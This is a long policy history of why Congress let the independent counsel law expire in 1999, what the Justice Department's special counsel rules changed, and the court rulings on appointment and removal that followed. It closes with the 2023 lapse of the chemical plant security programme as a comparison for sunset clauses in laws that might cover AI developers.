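By June 1998, three months before Starr's report, nearly three-quarters of respondents to a *Wall Street Journal*/NBC News poll had little confidence that it would be fair, and a majority of Republicans agreed. The figures are in the Congressional Record because Levin inserted a column that cited them. He also inserted five hostile editorials, so his selection is one-sided. But some of the criticism was hard to answer, because Starr had never been a prosecutor and continued his private law practice while investigating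 the president.

### Why Reno and Starr both wanted the law to end

On 17 March, Attorney General Janet Reno explained why she no longer supported the law. *Statement of Janet Reno* (Reno, 1999) traces her earlier support to Florida, where the governor could reassign a case if the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest. The new prosecutor was another elected official, who handled the case within an existing caseload and budget, and the original prosecutor had no further control over it. Reno had expected the federal law to work in much the same way.

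Attorney General Janet Reno argued that the law had failed to win public trust because the Attorney General, a member of the president's cabinet, still decided whether to open an inquiry, whether to ask for a counsel, what subject to refer and whether to remove the counsel. The Supreme Court had upheld the law in *Morrison v. Olson* partly because the executive kept these powers. If Reno was right, Congress could not fix the problem by amending the law, since taking the Attorney General out of the process would probably have made it unconstitutional.

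Reno's other main objection was that the law pushed independent counsels towards prosecution. Like Scalia in 1988, she contrasted the ordinary prosecutor's competing cases with the independent counsel's single target. She added that a counsel's reputation depended on one result, so a counsel who brought no charges might seem to have wasted years. She said she was describing the law, not any particular counsel.

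She also objected to the legal test that forced her to ask for a counsel. She had to do so if there were "reasonable grounds to believe that further investigation is warranted", which is nearly always true of an unresolved allegation. She could not close a case for lack of criminal intent unless she had clear and convincing evidence that the suspect lacked it. In an ordinary case, the department would drop the case unless it had some evidence of intent.

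Thompson had the opposite complaint about the trigger. In 1996 Clinton had accepted public money for his re-election campaign and agreed not to raise private money for it. His party then used "soft money", donations that escaped the normal federal limits, to pay for advertisements that helped him. Reno refused to ask for a counsel, although people she had put in charge of the investigation urged her to, and nobody could overrule her. So Republicans could complain that the law let Reno protect the president, while Democrats complained that Starr was persecuting him.

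Starr also opposed renewal when he testified on 14 April, in the last session. *Statement of Kenneth Starr* (Starr, 1999) begins with the weakness that Thompson had noticed, which was that Congress had required the Attorney General to seek a counsel but no court could enforce that duty. Starr argued that the law therefore relied entirely on the good faith of an official whose objectivity Congress had doubted, and that the public did not realise how much discretion she had.

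Most of his other points were about how little protection an independent counsel had. Defendants could challenge an independent counsel's jurisdiction with arguments that would not work against an ordinary prosecutor. Tucker's lawyers delayed one case for 16 months with such an argument before losing. Starr depended on the Justice Department for help that it could refuse or delay. When the White House attacked him, he had no institution to defend him, and replying only brought more attacks.

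Reno and Starr agreed that the law should end, but for largely opposite reasons. She thought independent counsels were too free of control, and he thought they were too exposed. Each also had an interest in blaming the statute, since the Justice Department would recover control of these cases and Starr could attribute much of his unpopularity to the structure he worked in. Other former officials shared their view, which is better evidence for it. Benjamin Civiletti, the Attorney General who had handled the first two cases, told the House that the law was beyond repair. The Los Angeles Times' *An Unmourned Death* noted that in December 1998 a bipartisan commission on the separation of powers had also found the law seriously flawed.

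Starr admitted that without a statute, a future president might fire a prosecutor and get away with it, and the public might doubt decisions not to charge. He supported a proposal by Howard Baker, a former Senate majority leader, for a cooling-off period in which Congress would let the law lapse, watch how the Justice Department chose its special counsels, and decide later.

### The witnesses who wanted to keep a court-appointed prosecutor

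Dash, who had been Starr's ethics adviser, gave the committee the fullest defence of the existing law. He argued that independent counsels were already accountable, because Congress could summon them, auditors checked their spending, reporters watched them constantly, and judges supervised their grand juries and trials as they would any prosecutor's. He also said that the tactics that had shocked people in Starr's case were routine at the Justice Department, and that prosecutors and FBI agents on loan from the government had carried them out.

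That is a good answer to the charge that Starr abused his powers, but it does not address Reno's point about incentives, because a prosecutor can use ordinary tactics in a case that most prosecutors would have dropped. Dash himself said that the law had lengthened an investigation: Starr could have announced his conclusion on Vincent Foster's suicide at least two years earlier, but kept gathering evidence because he had to write a final report. Dash wanted to abolish those reports and to stop counsels from moving into loosely related matters.

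Ken Gormley, a law professor at Duquesne University and Archibald Cox's biographer, thought Congress should rebuild the law around the rare crises it was designed for. In *Statement of Professor Ken Gormley* (1999), he estimated that the law covered nearly 240 people, most of them in subordinate posts. Both parties had learned to use it against opponents in what he called "political pinball".

Gormley proposed to make the procedure compulsory only for the president, the vice president, the Attorney General and the leaders of the president's campaign committees, and only for crimes they committed in office or while seeking it. A counsel would be appointed only if the Attorney General found substantial grounds to believe that someone had committed a felony. Most of the 20 investigations would have remained with ordinary prosecutors. The proposal would have removed much of the trivial work,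 but it would still have covered Clinton. The scope of the Lewinsky investigation would have depended on Gormley's separate proposal for tighter limits on jurisdiction.

Gormley did not think an expiry on 30 June would be a disaster. Like Baker and Starr, he preferred a temporary lapse to a hasty decision. Three witnesses with different views of the law's future had told the committee that missing the deadline was acceptable, which took the pressure off senators to act quickly.

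Groups that had helped to create or defend the law also stopped supporting the existing version. Public Citizen (1999), a consumer and government watchdog that had taken part in the debate over the 1978 act, opposed renewal without major changes. It wanted the court to approve each counsel's schedule and budget and to disqualify people who had recently held party posts. In case Congress let the law lapse, it also recommended an office inside the Justice Department whose head would serve longer than one presidential term and could be dismissed only for good cause.

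The American Bar Association, the country's largest lawyers' organisation, had supported the law in 1993 but now urged Congress to let it expire, as did Common Cause. Dash thought that both groups had given in to partisan attacks on Starr, but he offered no direct evidence for this.

### A reform bill with one day to run

The four senators tried to answer each criticism raised at the hearings. Their bill, S. 1297, would have renewed the law for five years and limited it to the president, the vice president, cabinet members and the White House chief of staff. The Attorney General would have had 120 days instead of 90 for a preliminary investigation, and could have issued subpoenas and called a grand jury. She would have needed "substantial" instead of "reasonable" grounds to request a counsel. Specter thought this change would have spared Alexis Herman an independent counsel investigation,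 because there was so little evidence to corroborate the allegations against her.

Counsels would have to work full time, submit an annual budget for auditors to review, and stay within their original subject unless a new matter was directly related to it. They would have two years to finish, although the judges could extend the period for good cause or to make up for delaying tactics. They would no longer have to report possible grounds for impeachment. The chief judge of each federal circuit would nominate candidates, and a lottery among appeals court judges would choose the panel that appointed the counsels.

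These changes did not resolve Reno's hardest objections. The Attorney General would still make the first decisions, and a counsel would still have one target and no competing cases. The budget would be an estimate rather than a cap, because Lieberman thought nobody could predict what an investigation would uncover. He also warned that a clause letting the judges decide whether a counsel had broken Justice Department rules might be unconstitutional.

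The sponsors defended the basic idea of an independent counsel by returning to Watergate. Specter repeated the testimony of Henry Ruth, Cox's deputy, that colleagues had hidden key documents in their underwear on the night of Cox's dismissal because they feared a raid. Lieberman had counted six special counsels who investigated high officials between Ulysses Grant's presidency and Nixon's, and administrations had dismissed three of them.

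The bill never reached a vote, and ProPublica's *S.1297* shows no action on it after the day of its introduction. One reason is that the Senate and the House could hardly have passed a rewritten statute in a day, even if every senator had supported it. The four sponsors had met several times to draft the bill, but they produced no text until the end of June, though the last hearing had ended on 14 April. Lieberman described the bill as a "work in progress" that would need further hearings. The sponsors were preparing for the cooling-off period, not trying to prevent the lapse.

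The four senators also lacked the support of Chairman Thompson, who wanted the Attorney General to choose special counsels at her own discretion. In July Trent Lott, the majority leader, placed Thompson's bill on the Senate calendar without sending it to committee, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Thompson Plan to Give Attorney General Authority to Appoint Special Counsel*. Lott did not do the same for the four senators' bill, but neither bill became law.

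The House did even less. The House Judiciary Committee's *Reauthorization of the Independent Counsel Statute, Part I* (2000) opens with George Gekas, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the subcommittee, explaining that he had planned to wait until Starr finished. Starr was still at work in March, so Gekas began anyway, less than four months before the law expired. Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, had offered a reform bill in three successive Congresses. Gekas's subcommittee had once approved it by voice vote, but it never reached the House floor.

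The savings clause let five independent counsel offices, including Starr's, continue their work after the law expired. On the day it expired, Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official and friend of the Clintons, pleaded guilty to charges that Starr had brought.

### Which explanations fit the record

Congress let the law expire without a roll-call vote on renewal, so any explanation has to rely on what members said and what had changed since the law was last renewed in 1994.

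The most widely accepted explanation is that both parties had by then been targets of investigations under the law. Thompson said that Capitol Hill was "littered with the carcasses of gored oxen on both sides", and Gekas observed that members of each party had been in the other's position. On the day of the first hearing, the Los Angeles Times reported almost universal disdain for the law, even though the parties had just split sharply over impeachment. Specter and Lieberman, who had good reason to play down this consensus, also acknowledged it.

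This explanation fits the timing. In 1994 Republicans had complaints about Walsh, but most Democrats still valued the law. By 1999 Clinton's officials had faced seven investigations, as many as Reagan's. The Justice Department changed its position late in that period. Gekas recalled that it had still testified for the law in 1996, when four of the seven had already begun. The other three, which were smaller, all came later, as did the dispute over campaign money, the Lewinsky investigation and impeachment. Reno may have reached her conclusions honestly, but the law had always had the general flaws she described.

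Republicans controlled both chambers and might have been expected to keep a law that could still hurt a Democratic president. Thompson's anger over campaign finance helps explain why they did not, because a counsel was useless to them if Reno would not ask for one. Republicans may also have been thinking that after the 2000 election the next target could be one of their own, as a *Detroit Free Press* editorial had warned them in 1998. That is a reasonable guess, but the leading Republicans at the hearings did not give it as their reason.

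The law's design flaws also mattered, but they do not explain by themselves why it expired in 1999. Senators had recognised the low trigger in 1981, and Scalia had described the danger of a prosecutor with one target in 1988, but Congress renewed the law after both. By 1999, repeated amendments had made it harder to believe that another would work. Even Levin, who had helped write all three renewals, said the law should lapse unless Congress could stop the abuses. The hearings show most clearly that almost no one still defended the old text.

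Exhaustion after impeachment probably affected the timing of the law's expiry, but it does not explain why Congress never revived the law. Baker, Starr and Gormley all recommended delay because of it, and Lieberman hoped that passions would subside as they had after Iran-Contra. If exhaustion had been the main cause, support should have recovered once tempers cooled, as it did after the 1992 lapse. Lieberman and Levin introduced another version in October 2003 (Congressional Record, *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, 2003), but it did not become law.

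Control of the committee mattered more than the loss of the law's sponsors, since a sceptical chairman could hold thorough hearings and still advance a different bill. Cohen, the law's most experienced Republican supporter, had left the Senate and become Clinton's defence secretary in 1997. But Levin remained, Collins now held Cohen's seat, and the reform bill had two sponsors from each party.

The Federalist Society's *The Independent Counsel* (1999), a newsletter from a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, offered another possible explanation, that politicians of both parties were tired of fighting through legal accusations. It noted that the House had recently changed its ethics procedures after both parties' leaders faced numerous complaints, and that only one new investigation had followed. Members may well have felt that way, but the newsletter presented this as speculation,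 and the hearings provide little evidence for or against it.

These explanations all concern why the law had few supporters. Because of the sunset clause, that lack of support was enough to end it. Opponents did not have to defeat the reform bill, agree on a replacement or go on record against a Watergate reform. They could also accept what would follow expiry, since Reno's department was already preparing rules for special counsels. Congress had met the 1983 and 1988 deadlines, which carried the same legal consequence, but large majorities wanted the law in those years, so the deadlines affected only when they acted.

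### Would Congress have repealed a permanent law?

If Congress had never put an expiry date in the 1978 act, the law's opponents in 1999 would have had to pass a repeal bill, which would have needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, a majority in the House and Clinton's signature.

The House and Senate committee chairmen were at least open to a different system, and the Justice Department wanted the law to end. Clinton had praised it in 1994, but having just survived an impeachment trial, he would probably have signed a repeal. The hearings suggest that a bipartisan majority would have been willing to let the law end.

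A senator willing to let the law expire would not necessarily have voted to repeal it, and Specter claimed only that a majority preferred expiry. Forty-one senators could have blocked a simple repeal. Some Democrats who disliked Starr would have hesitated to abolish a procedure for investigating presidents weeks after acquitting a president, and Republicans would have had to explain why they were ending it while Starr was still at work. Levin had said he could not accept having no mechanism at all. Repeal would therefore probably have required a replacement, and senators disagreed about what it should be. Thompson wanted the Attorney General to choose the prosecutor, while Levin and his co-sponsors wanted judges to do it.

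Because the law had a sunset clause, that disagreement ended it. Had the law been permanent, Congress would probably have kept it beyond 1999, at least for a time, and perhaps narrowed it, although Dickey's experience shows that even a popular reform could fail to reach the floor when no deadline required action. This is a judgement, since those votes never took place. A permanent law might also have fallen out of use without being repealed, because any Attorney General willing to take the criticism could have declined to request a counsel, as Reno did over the 1996 campaign.

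## What replaced the independent counsel law

On 30 June 1999, the day the law expired, Attorney General Janet Reno signed the rules that replaced it. They govern special counsels, prosecutors whom the Attorney General appoints to take over sensitive cases. The Department of Justice published the rules as *Office of Special Counsel* (1999) on 9 July, but they took effect on 1 July. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The department argued that these rules were exempt because they concerned its own management, and that the law's imminent expiry would have justified skipping those steps anyway.

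During the earlier lapse, Reno wrote rules for Robert Fiske that covered only his case. In 1999 she had standing rules ready for any case, and they gave the Attorney General much more control than the Fiske rules had.

### How the rules differ from the statute

The table compares the rules with the statute in its final form.

| | Statute (1994 version) | Rules (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| When to appoint | The Attorney General had to request a counsel if further investigation was warranted, and had to decide within fixed time limits | The Attorney General appoints one if a criminal investigation is warranted, a conflict of interest or other extraordinary circumstance exists, and an outside prosecutor would serve the public interest; no time limit |
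| Who chooses the prosecutor | Three judges | The Attorney General |
| Who sets the scope | Three judges, who could include related matters | The Attorney General, who must also approve any new subject |
| Who can overrule a decision | No official, except on certain wiretap matters | The Attorney General |
| Grounds for removal | Good cause or disability; the counsel could sue for reinstatement | Misconduct, dereliction of duty, incapacity, conflict of interest or other good cause, including breach of department policy; the rules create no right to sue |
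| Final report | To the judges, who could publish it | To the Attorney General, in confidence |
| Reports to Congress | Possible grounds for impeachment, and audited spending | Notice when the Attorney General appoints or removes a counsel and when the case ends |

Several of the changes addressed complaints from the hearings. The Department of Justice said the public final report encouraged counsels to investigate too much, because they feared criticism for leaving anything out. The rules require special counsels to put the job ahead of other professional work, a response to Starr's private practice. A special counsel investigating a false statement about a government programme has to ask the Attorney General before investigating the programme itself.

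The largest change is that the Attorney General can overrule the special counsel. The Attorney General can demand an explanation for any step and block it if it is "so inappropriate or unwarranted" under the department's established practices that it should not go ahead. In doing so, the Attorney General must give the special counsel's views great weight. The Attorney General must also report any blocked step to the leaders of both Judiciary Committees, but only when the investigation ends, which may be years after the decision.

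Special counsels must also follow the department's ordinary approval procedures, but they can take an exceptional case directly to the Attorney General. The department argued that review by career officials would supply "institutional memory" and keep a counsel from becoming too narrow. The procedures cover matters that take up much of a special counsel's time. The Congressional Research Service noted, for example, that prosecutors need approval to subpoena the target of an investigation or to make a non-prosecution agreement with a high-level federal official. They must also notify the Attorney General of major developments, such as bringing a public figure before a grand jury.

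The 1999 rules therefore protect a prosecutor less than the 1973 regulation did, which barred the Attorney General from countermanding Archibald Cox's decisions but failed to prevent his dismissal. They also give the Attorney General a larger role in these cases, although Reno had told the Senate that the Attorney General's role in the old system was one reason the public distrusted it. This larger role still fits her position, because she wanted one identifiable official to be responsible for the result. But the Attorney General still serves the president, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the conflict of interest behind the 1978 law might remain unresolved.

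The special counsel rules that replaced the law have no expiry date. *Conduct and accountability*, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations on overruling and removing a special counsel, had the same wording in June 2026 as in 1999. But an Attorney General can amend or revoke the rules without asking Congress.

### The savings clause and the case that ran until 2006

After the law expired, the savings clause in the U.S. Code kept the whole independent counsel chapter in effect for pending cases. The remaining counsels kept their protection from removal, and the judges and auditors kept their duties. Without the clause, officials under investigation could have escaped an independent prosecutor merely because Congress had not renewed the law.

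David Barrett's investigation of Henry Cisneros, Clinton's housing secretary, exposed a weakness in the clause. Barrett was examining whether Cisneros had lied in an FBI background check about payments to a former mistress. A grand jury indicted Cisneros on 18 counts, PBS reported, but the case ended in September 1999 with a misdemeanour plea and a $10,000 fine. Barrett continued his investigation for more than six years after that.

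The Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit* (2007) gives the main dates. The judges appointed Barrett on 24 May 1995 and restricted him on 17 March 2003 to the tasks needed to close his office. He submitted his final report under seal in August 2004, and the judges released it on 19 January 2006. The office closed on 3 May 2006, almost seven years after the law expired. HeraldNet's *Clinton-era investigation finally comes to an end* (2006) called Barrett's investigation the longest under the law. His report accused the Clinton administration of obstructing his inquiry into possible tax violations by Cisneros, and former officials flatly denied the accusation.

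PBS put the cost of Barrett's investigation at more than $21 million in January 2006. The Congressional Research Service counted $24.4 million through September 2005. Its total is probably more complete because it includes other agencies' spending and reimbursed legal fees where figures were available. Barrett's office spent another $366,440 in the six months to September 2006, although it closed early in that period. A court also awarded $132,404 in legal fees to people he had investigated but not indicted, which brings the final cost to about $25 million or more. The GAO checked that the office had recorded its spending accurately, but it did not have to judge whether the spending was reasonable.

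The savings clause let Barrett decide when his work was complete, but the judges could close an office whose work was substantially finished. The termination provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, required the judges to consider closing an office after two years, after two more, and then every year. They should have done five of these reviews before they restricted Barrett in 2003, so they share responsibility for the delay.

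Congress could also have ended the investigation, but it had put an expiry date on the statute and none on the savings clause, so those who wanted Barrett to stop needed the votes to pass a new law. In 2005 the Senate tried to cut him off with a provision that negotiators later dropped, according to a newspaper report quoted in a blog post, Off the Kuff's *It's only "partisan" when you attack me*. House Republican leaders had become convinced that Democrats wanted to suppress embarrassing findings about the Clinton administration.

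### Special counsels and the bill to protect them

Reno first used the rules in September 1999, when she appointed John Danforth, a former Republican senator, to investigate the federal government's conduct in the deadly siege of a religious group's compound near Waco, Texas. His investigation cost $15.5 million, more than all but five of the 20 independent counsel investigations, so an inquiry could evidently be expensive even without a court-appointed prosecutor.

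The Attorney General does not have to use the 1999 special counsel rules. In December 2003 the acting Attorney General used his general authority, rather than the rules, to appoint Patrick Fitzgerald, a serving federal prosecutor, to investigate who had disclosed the identity of an undercover intelligence officer. John Durham and David Weiss were also serving federal prosecutors when they became special counsels in 2020 and 2023, although the rules call for someone from outside the government.

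Five special counsels took office between 2017 and 2023. Robert Mueller investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election and Russia's possible links with Donald Trump's campaign. John Durham examined the origins of the FBI's Russia inquiry. Jack Smith investigated Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election and his handling of classified documents. Robert Hur investigated President Joe Biden's handling of classified documents, and David Weiss prosecuted Biden's son Hunter. Biden's own Attorney General, Merrick Garland, appointed Hur and Weiss, so an Attorney General with full discretion will sometimes authorise an investigation that hurts the president.

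Mueller's case tested the protection against removal. According to his final report, in June 2017 Trump told the White House counsel, Donald McGahn, to have Mueller removed, and McGahn refused. Mueller finished his work in March 2019. He kept his position partly because McGahn refused and because firing him was politically risky, and it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

In April 2018 the Republican senators Lindsey Graham and Thom Tillis and the Democratic senators Cory Booker and Chris Coons tried to put the protection into a statute by introducing S. 2644, the Special Counsel Independence and Integrity Act. It would have required written reasons for a dismissal and given a dismissed special counsel ten days to challenge it in court. The bill was meant to protect Mueller, and it built on the department's 1999 rules instead of the 1978 law. It used the same grounds for removal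 as those rules and left the appointment with the Attorney General.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill to protect special counsels by 14 votes to 7, but Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, refused to bring it to the floor. He said there was no sign that Trump would fire Mueller. John Cornyn, his deputy, doubted that the president would sign the bill. House Democrats failed to attach the text to three tax bills that September, and new versions in 2019 also failed. The bill's supporters needed the president's party to cooperate, and then either the signature of a president under investigation or enough votes to override his veto. Before 1999 a statute already provided that protection, and a president who wanted to remove it would have had to get a bill through Congress or wait for the statute to expire.

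### The court rulings on appointment and removal

The expiry also left special counsels without a statute that expressly authorised their appointment, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2002. The Justice Department relied on general laws that let the Attorney General run the department, delegate work and hire lawyers.

In July 2024 Judge Aileen Cannon, of the federal trial court in southern Florida, dismissed the classified documents case against Trump. She ruled that those laws did not authorise an Attorney General to give a private citizen like Smith the powers of a federal prosecutor. Other courts had accepted such appointments, including the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld Mueller's in 2019. The department appealed but abandoned the case after Trump won the 2024 election, so no higher court reviewed her ruling. It does not bind other judges, but a future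 defendant can repeat the argument. An appointment under the 1978 law would not have had this weakness, because Congress had authorised such appointments in detail.

The Supreme Court made a more far-reaching decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving any of the reasons that its statute required. The Court held, six to three, that the president could do so, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the commissioners from dismissal without cause. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss at will the officers who exercise it. The majority also held that an agency exercises that power when it carries out a congressional mandate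 against private parties.

The justices did not overrule *Morrison v. Olson*, which had upheld the independent counsel law. They treated it as a ruling about inferior officers and did not decide whether Congress can still protect such officers from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies this as an open question. Defenders of a new independent counsel law could still rely on *Morrison*, but they would face a majority whose reasoning is close to Scalia's dissent in that case.

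Congress probably cannot protect the leaders of a new agency that writes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them or sues them in the government's name. This would include a federal AI regulator with such powers. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day because of the central bank's distinct history. The majority also distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. An office that only collected information and reported to Congress might therefore have protected leaders, but it could not punish anyone.

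Congress can still limit a president's influence in other ways, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a supermajority large enough to need votes from the minority party's members. Both rules slow an agency down, and a president or Senate that wanted it to do nothing could leave seats empty. An agency would also probably survive the loss of its independence. The majority pointed out that in earlier cases the Court had struck down the removal protection and left the rest of the law in force, which could give a president control of powers that Congress had meant to keep independent.

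### What the expiry cost

Judges no longer choose the prosecutor, set the limits of the case or decide whether to publish the final report. When Mueller finished, Attorney General William Barr summarised the main conclusions himself and released a redacted report almost four weeks later. Under the expired law, Mueller would have reported to the judges, and to the House if he found possible grounds for impeachment.

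Regular outside audits also stopped being mandatory. The GAO had to audit independent counsels every six months, but when it audited Fitzgerald, it noted that he had prepared his accounts voluntarily.

The end of the Attorney General's duty to request a counsel is a smaller loss than it appears, because Janet Reno's refusal to request one over the 1996 campaign had already shown that nobody could enforce the duty. Attorneys General also no longer have to explain a refusal to judges.

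Evidence that Attorneys General have misused their new power to overrule special counsels is harder to find. Barr told Congress that the department had not blocked any step Mueller proposed. His statement does not rule out informal pressure, or a special counsel not proposing a step because the Attorney General might reject it, and neither would leave much trace.

The claim that the law's expiry caused a loss of working knowledge is mostly supposition. Each independent counsel set up a temporary office, so the law never had a permanent staff whose experience could be lost. PolicyRisk notes that counsels had to transfer their records to the National Archives when they finished. The Justice Department may even have gained knowledge, since special counsels now draw on its career officials.

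Of the four senators who tried to save the law in 1999, only Susan Collins was still in office when S. 2644 was introduced. The bill still got through committee, and it failed because McConnell would not schedule a vote, not because Congress lacked expertise.

### Whether the expiry date worked

Critics of the independent counsel law saw its expiry as a success. In the 2005 newspaper column *Cost of Cisneros probe tops $21 million*, Thomasson called the law ill-advised political legislation that should never have existed, and cited Barrett's spending as further proof. On this view, the expiry date let Congress remove a law that both parties had come to distrust, without risking a failed repeal. The Justice Department had a replacement ready, pending cases continued, and special counsels have since investigated presidents of both parties.

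Those who valued the independent counsel's independence regard the law as a safeguard that Congress has never restored. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service cited commentators who warned that giving the Attorney General more discretion would increase the conflict of interest. The best evidence for their view is S. 2644, a 2018 bill that senators of both parties backed to protect a prosecutor who was investigating the president. The president's allies were able to prevent a floor vote on it.

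The first view is more convincing about the old statute, and the second about what followed. Almost nobody in 1999 defended the law as it stood, and its strongest feature, the court panel, had not kept Starr above suspicion or made Barrett finish his investigation. But Congress never chose between a court-appointed prosecutor and one answerable to the Attorney General. The Justice Department made that choice by issuing a rule, and anyone who has wanted a different answer since has needed a new act of Congress.

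Waiting also made the law harder to restore. In 1999 Congress could have rewritten it under a Supreme Court decision that only one justice had opposed. After *Slaughter*, a new version would be much less likely to survive a court challenge. The expiry date does not fully explain this, because a permanent independent counsel law would have faced the same change in the Court, and someone under investigation would very probably have asked the Court to strike it down.

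## Two security laws that lapsed despite wide support: chemical plants in 2023 and cyber threat sharing in 2025

Since 1999, two security laws have lapsed even though, unlike the independent counsel law, they still had the support of large majorities. Under one, the government inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The other protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. Because both laws deal with private companies, they are more similar than the independent counsel law to rules that would require AI developers to accept audits or report incidents.

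### How the chemical plant rules worked

In 2006 Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at chemical plants, because terrorists might release toxic chemicals on site or steal them for an attack elsewhere. The department issued its rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, in 2007. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme.

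Any site holding more than a set amount of one of 322 listed chemicals had to report it, apart from exempt sites such as waterworks. About 42,000 sites had reported by December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020). The department judged 3,310 of them to be high-risk.

Each high-risk plant had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering matters such as fencing, computer security and staff training. Inspectors visited before the department approved the plan and every two years after that, and the department could order a plant to correct its failures. It could not require any particular measure, so a plant could choose its own guards, locks and alarms as long as they provided the level of security that its risk required.

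One of the standards required companies to check anyone with access to dangerous chemicals for terrorist ties. Companies cannot see the federal terrorist watchlist, so they needed the government's help. From 2015, plants could submit names for the department to check.

Over 15 years the number of high-risk plants fell from more than 7,000 to fewer than 3,500. Supporters credited the programme, since a plant could escape the rules by keeping fewer dangerous chemicals. That probably explains only part of the fall, because the Congressional Research Service counted only hundreds of plants that had made such changes.

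The department spent about $70 million a year on the programme, and industry groups said that compliance was expensive, but many regulated companies still supported it. Members of Congress thought the companies liked its flexibility, though what the companies had already spent on compliance may also have mattered. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that if the programme ended, plants would not recover their investment and might have to compete with new firms that had never needed to make one.

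### Extensions from 2009 to 2023

The original sunset clause would have ended the department's authority on 4 October 2009. According to Shea's *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2014), Congress extended that authority in a series of spending acts over the next five years.

Those short-term extensions hurt the programme. *Securing Our Nation’s Chemical Facilities* (2019), a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing transcript, opens with the committee's chairman, the Mississippi Democrat Bennie Thompson, recalling that the department had struggled to keep staff and make long-term policy. Companies had not known whether the rules would still apply the following year.

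In July 2014 the House passed a bill that would have made the authority permanent, but the act that became law that December set it to expire after four years. David Wulf, who ran the programme, told the 2019 hearing that even four years of certainty had brought unprecedented progress, and that the rules had led plants to improve their security by 55 per cent on average. That figure came from the department itself, and Wulf wanted another long renewal.

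Congress passed the next two extensions shortly before the authority would have lapsed. The *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Extension Act* (2019), passed in January 2019, added 15 months. *Public Law 116–150* (2020) moved the expiry date from 23 July 2020 to 27 July 2023, and the president signed it one day before the authority would have ended. Earlier in 2020 his administration had proposed to stop funding the programme, although his Secretary of Homeland Security had urged Congress in 2018 to renew it.

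The Congressional Research Service wrote that keeping an expiry date would make a future Congress decide again whether the programme was worth continuing, but might also increase uncertainty for the companies. By 2023 Congress was using the dates mainly to postpone that decision.

### One objection in July 2023

Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the next renewal bill, H.R. 4470, on 6 July 2023, three weeks before the deadline, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. The bill's only change to the law was to replace "2023" with "2025".

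Democrats on the House committee had offered ten modest amendments, on matters such as inspector training and the information firefighters receive. Donald Payne, a New Jersey Democrat, told the House that Republicans had rejected them only because they feared any change might complicate passage in the Senate. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023* (2023), members of both parties promised to improve the programme once they had saved it.

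The committee made one change, moving the new expiry date to 27 July 2025, when no spending bill that Congress had to pass would normally be ready. Chemical Facility Security News (2023), a specialist blog, noted that with the date first proposed, Congress could have put the next extension into such a bill.

On 25 July the House passed the bill by 409 votes to 1. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, cast the only vote against it.

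The next afternoon Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass the House bill. He had introduced a five-year extension with senators of both parties, but the law was due to expire the following day. He listed companies and trade groups that supported renewal, including Dow, BASF and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, in an exchange printed in the Congressional Record under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He said of the programme, "I am actually for it", but gave several reasons to doubt it. He argued that insurers had made plants put up fences before the government got involved, and that large companies liked regulation because it kept small competitors out. He also complained that the committee had held no hearing on the programme since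 its last renewal, and that auditors had found it duplicated other agencies' work.

Paul then offered to allow the extension if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would require the government to check every new bill for overlap with existing programmes. Peters replied that his committee had approved that bill but other committees had concerns. He said the programme should not lapse over a "completely unrelated bill". Each senator blocked the other's request, and the Senate soon left for its summer recess.

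Some of Paul's criticisms had substance. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) summarised the audit he had in mind, which compared the standards with eight other federal chemical security programmes and found some duplicated requirements in six of them. It also found gaps where the law exempted certain plants. Paul was also right that the Senate had not reviewed the programme, even though an expiry date is supposed to force a review. But he was ready to extend the chemical rules unchanged, without asking for a hearing, in exchange for a bill about how Congress handles legislation.

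### What stopped on 28 July 2023

According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, after the lapse plants no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, and the agency could not inspect them or enforce the rules. The agency also closed the online portal plants used to enrol in the vetting programme. Approved security plans lost their force at once, whereas pending independent counsel cases could continue after that law expired.

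The roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs and moved to ChemLock, a voluntary advice service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

Four months later Murray (2023), the agency's head of chemical security, reported in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that inspectors had been making 160 visits a month and finding security gaps on more than a third of them. At that pace they would have made about 5,800 visits in the three years after the lapse and found gaps on more than 1,900.

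These figures count against Paul's guess that operators would protect their plants anyway, since inspectors were finding gaps even where operators knew they would be inspected. The gaps included unmonitored alarm systems and missing background checks. But the figures come from an agency that wanted its powers back, and they do not show how many of the gaps a terrorist could have used.

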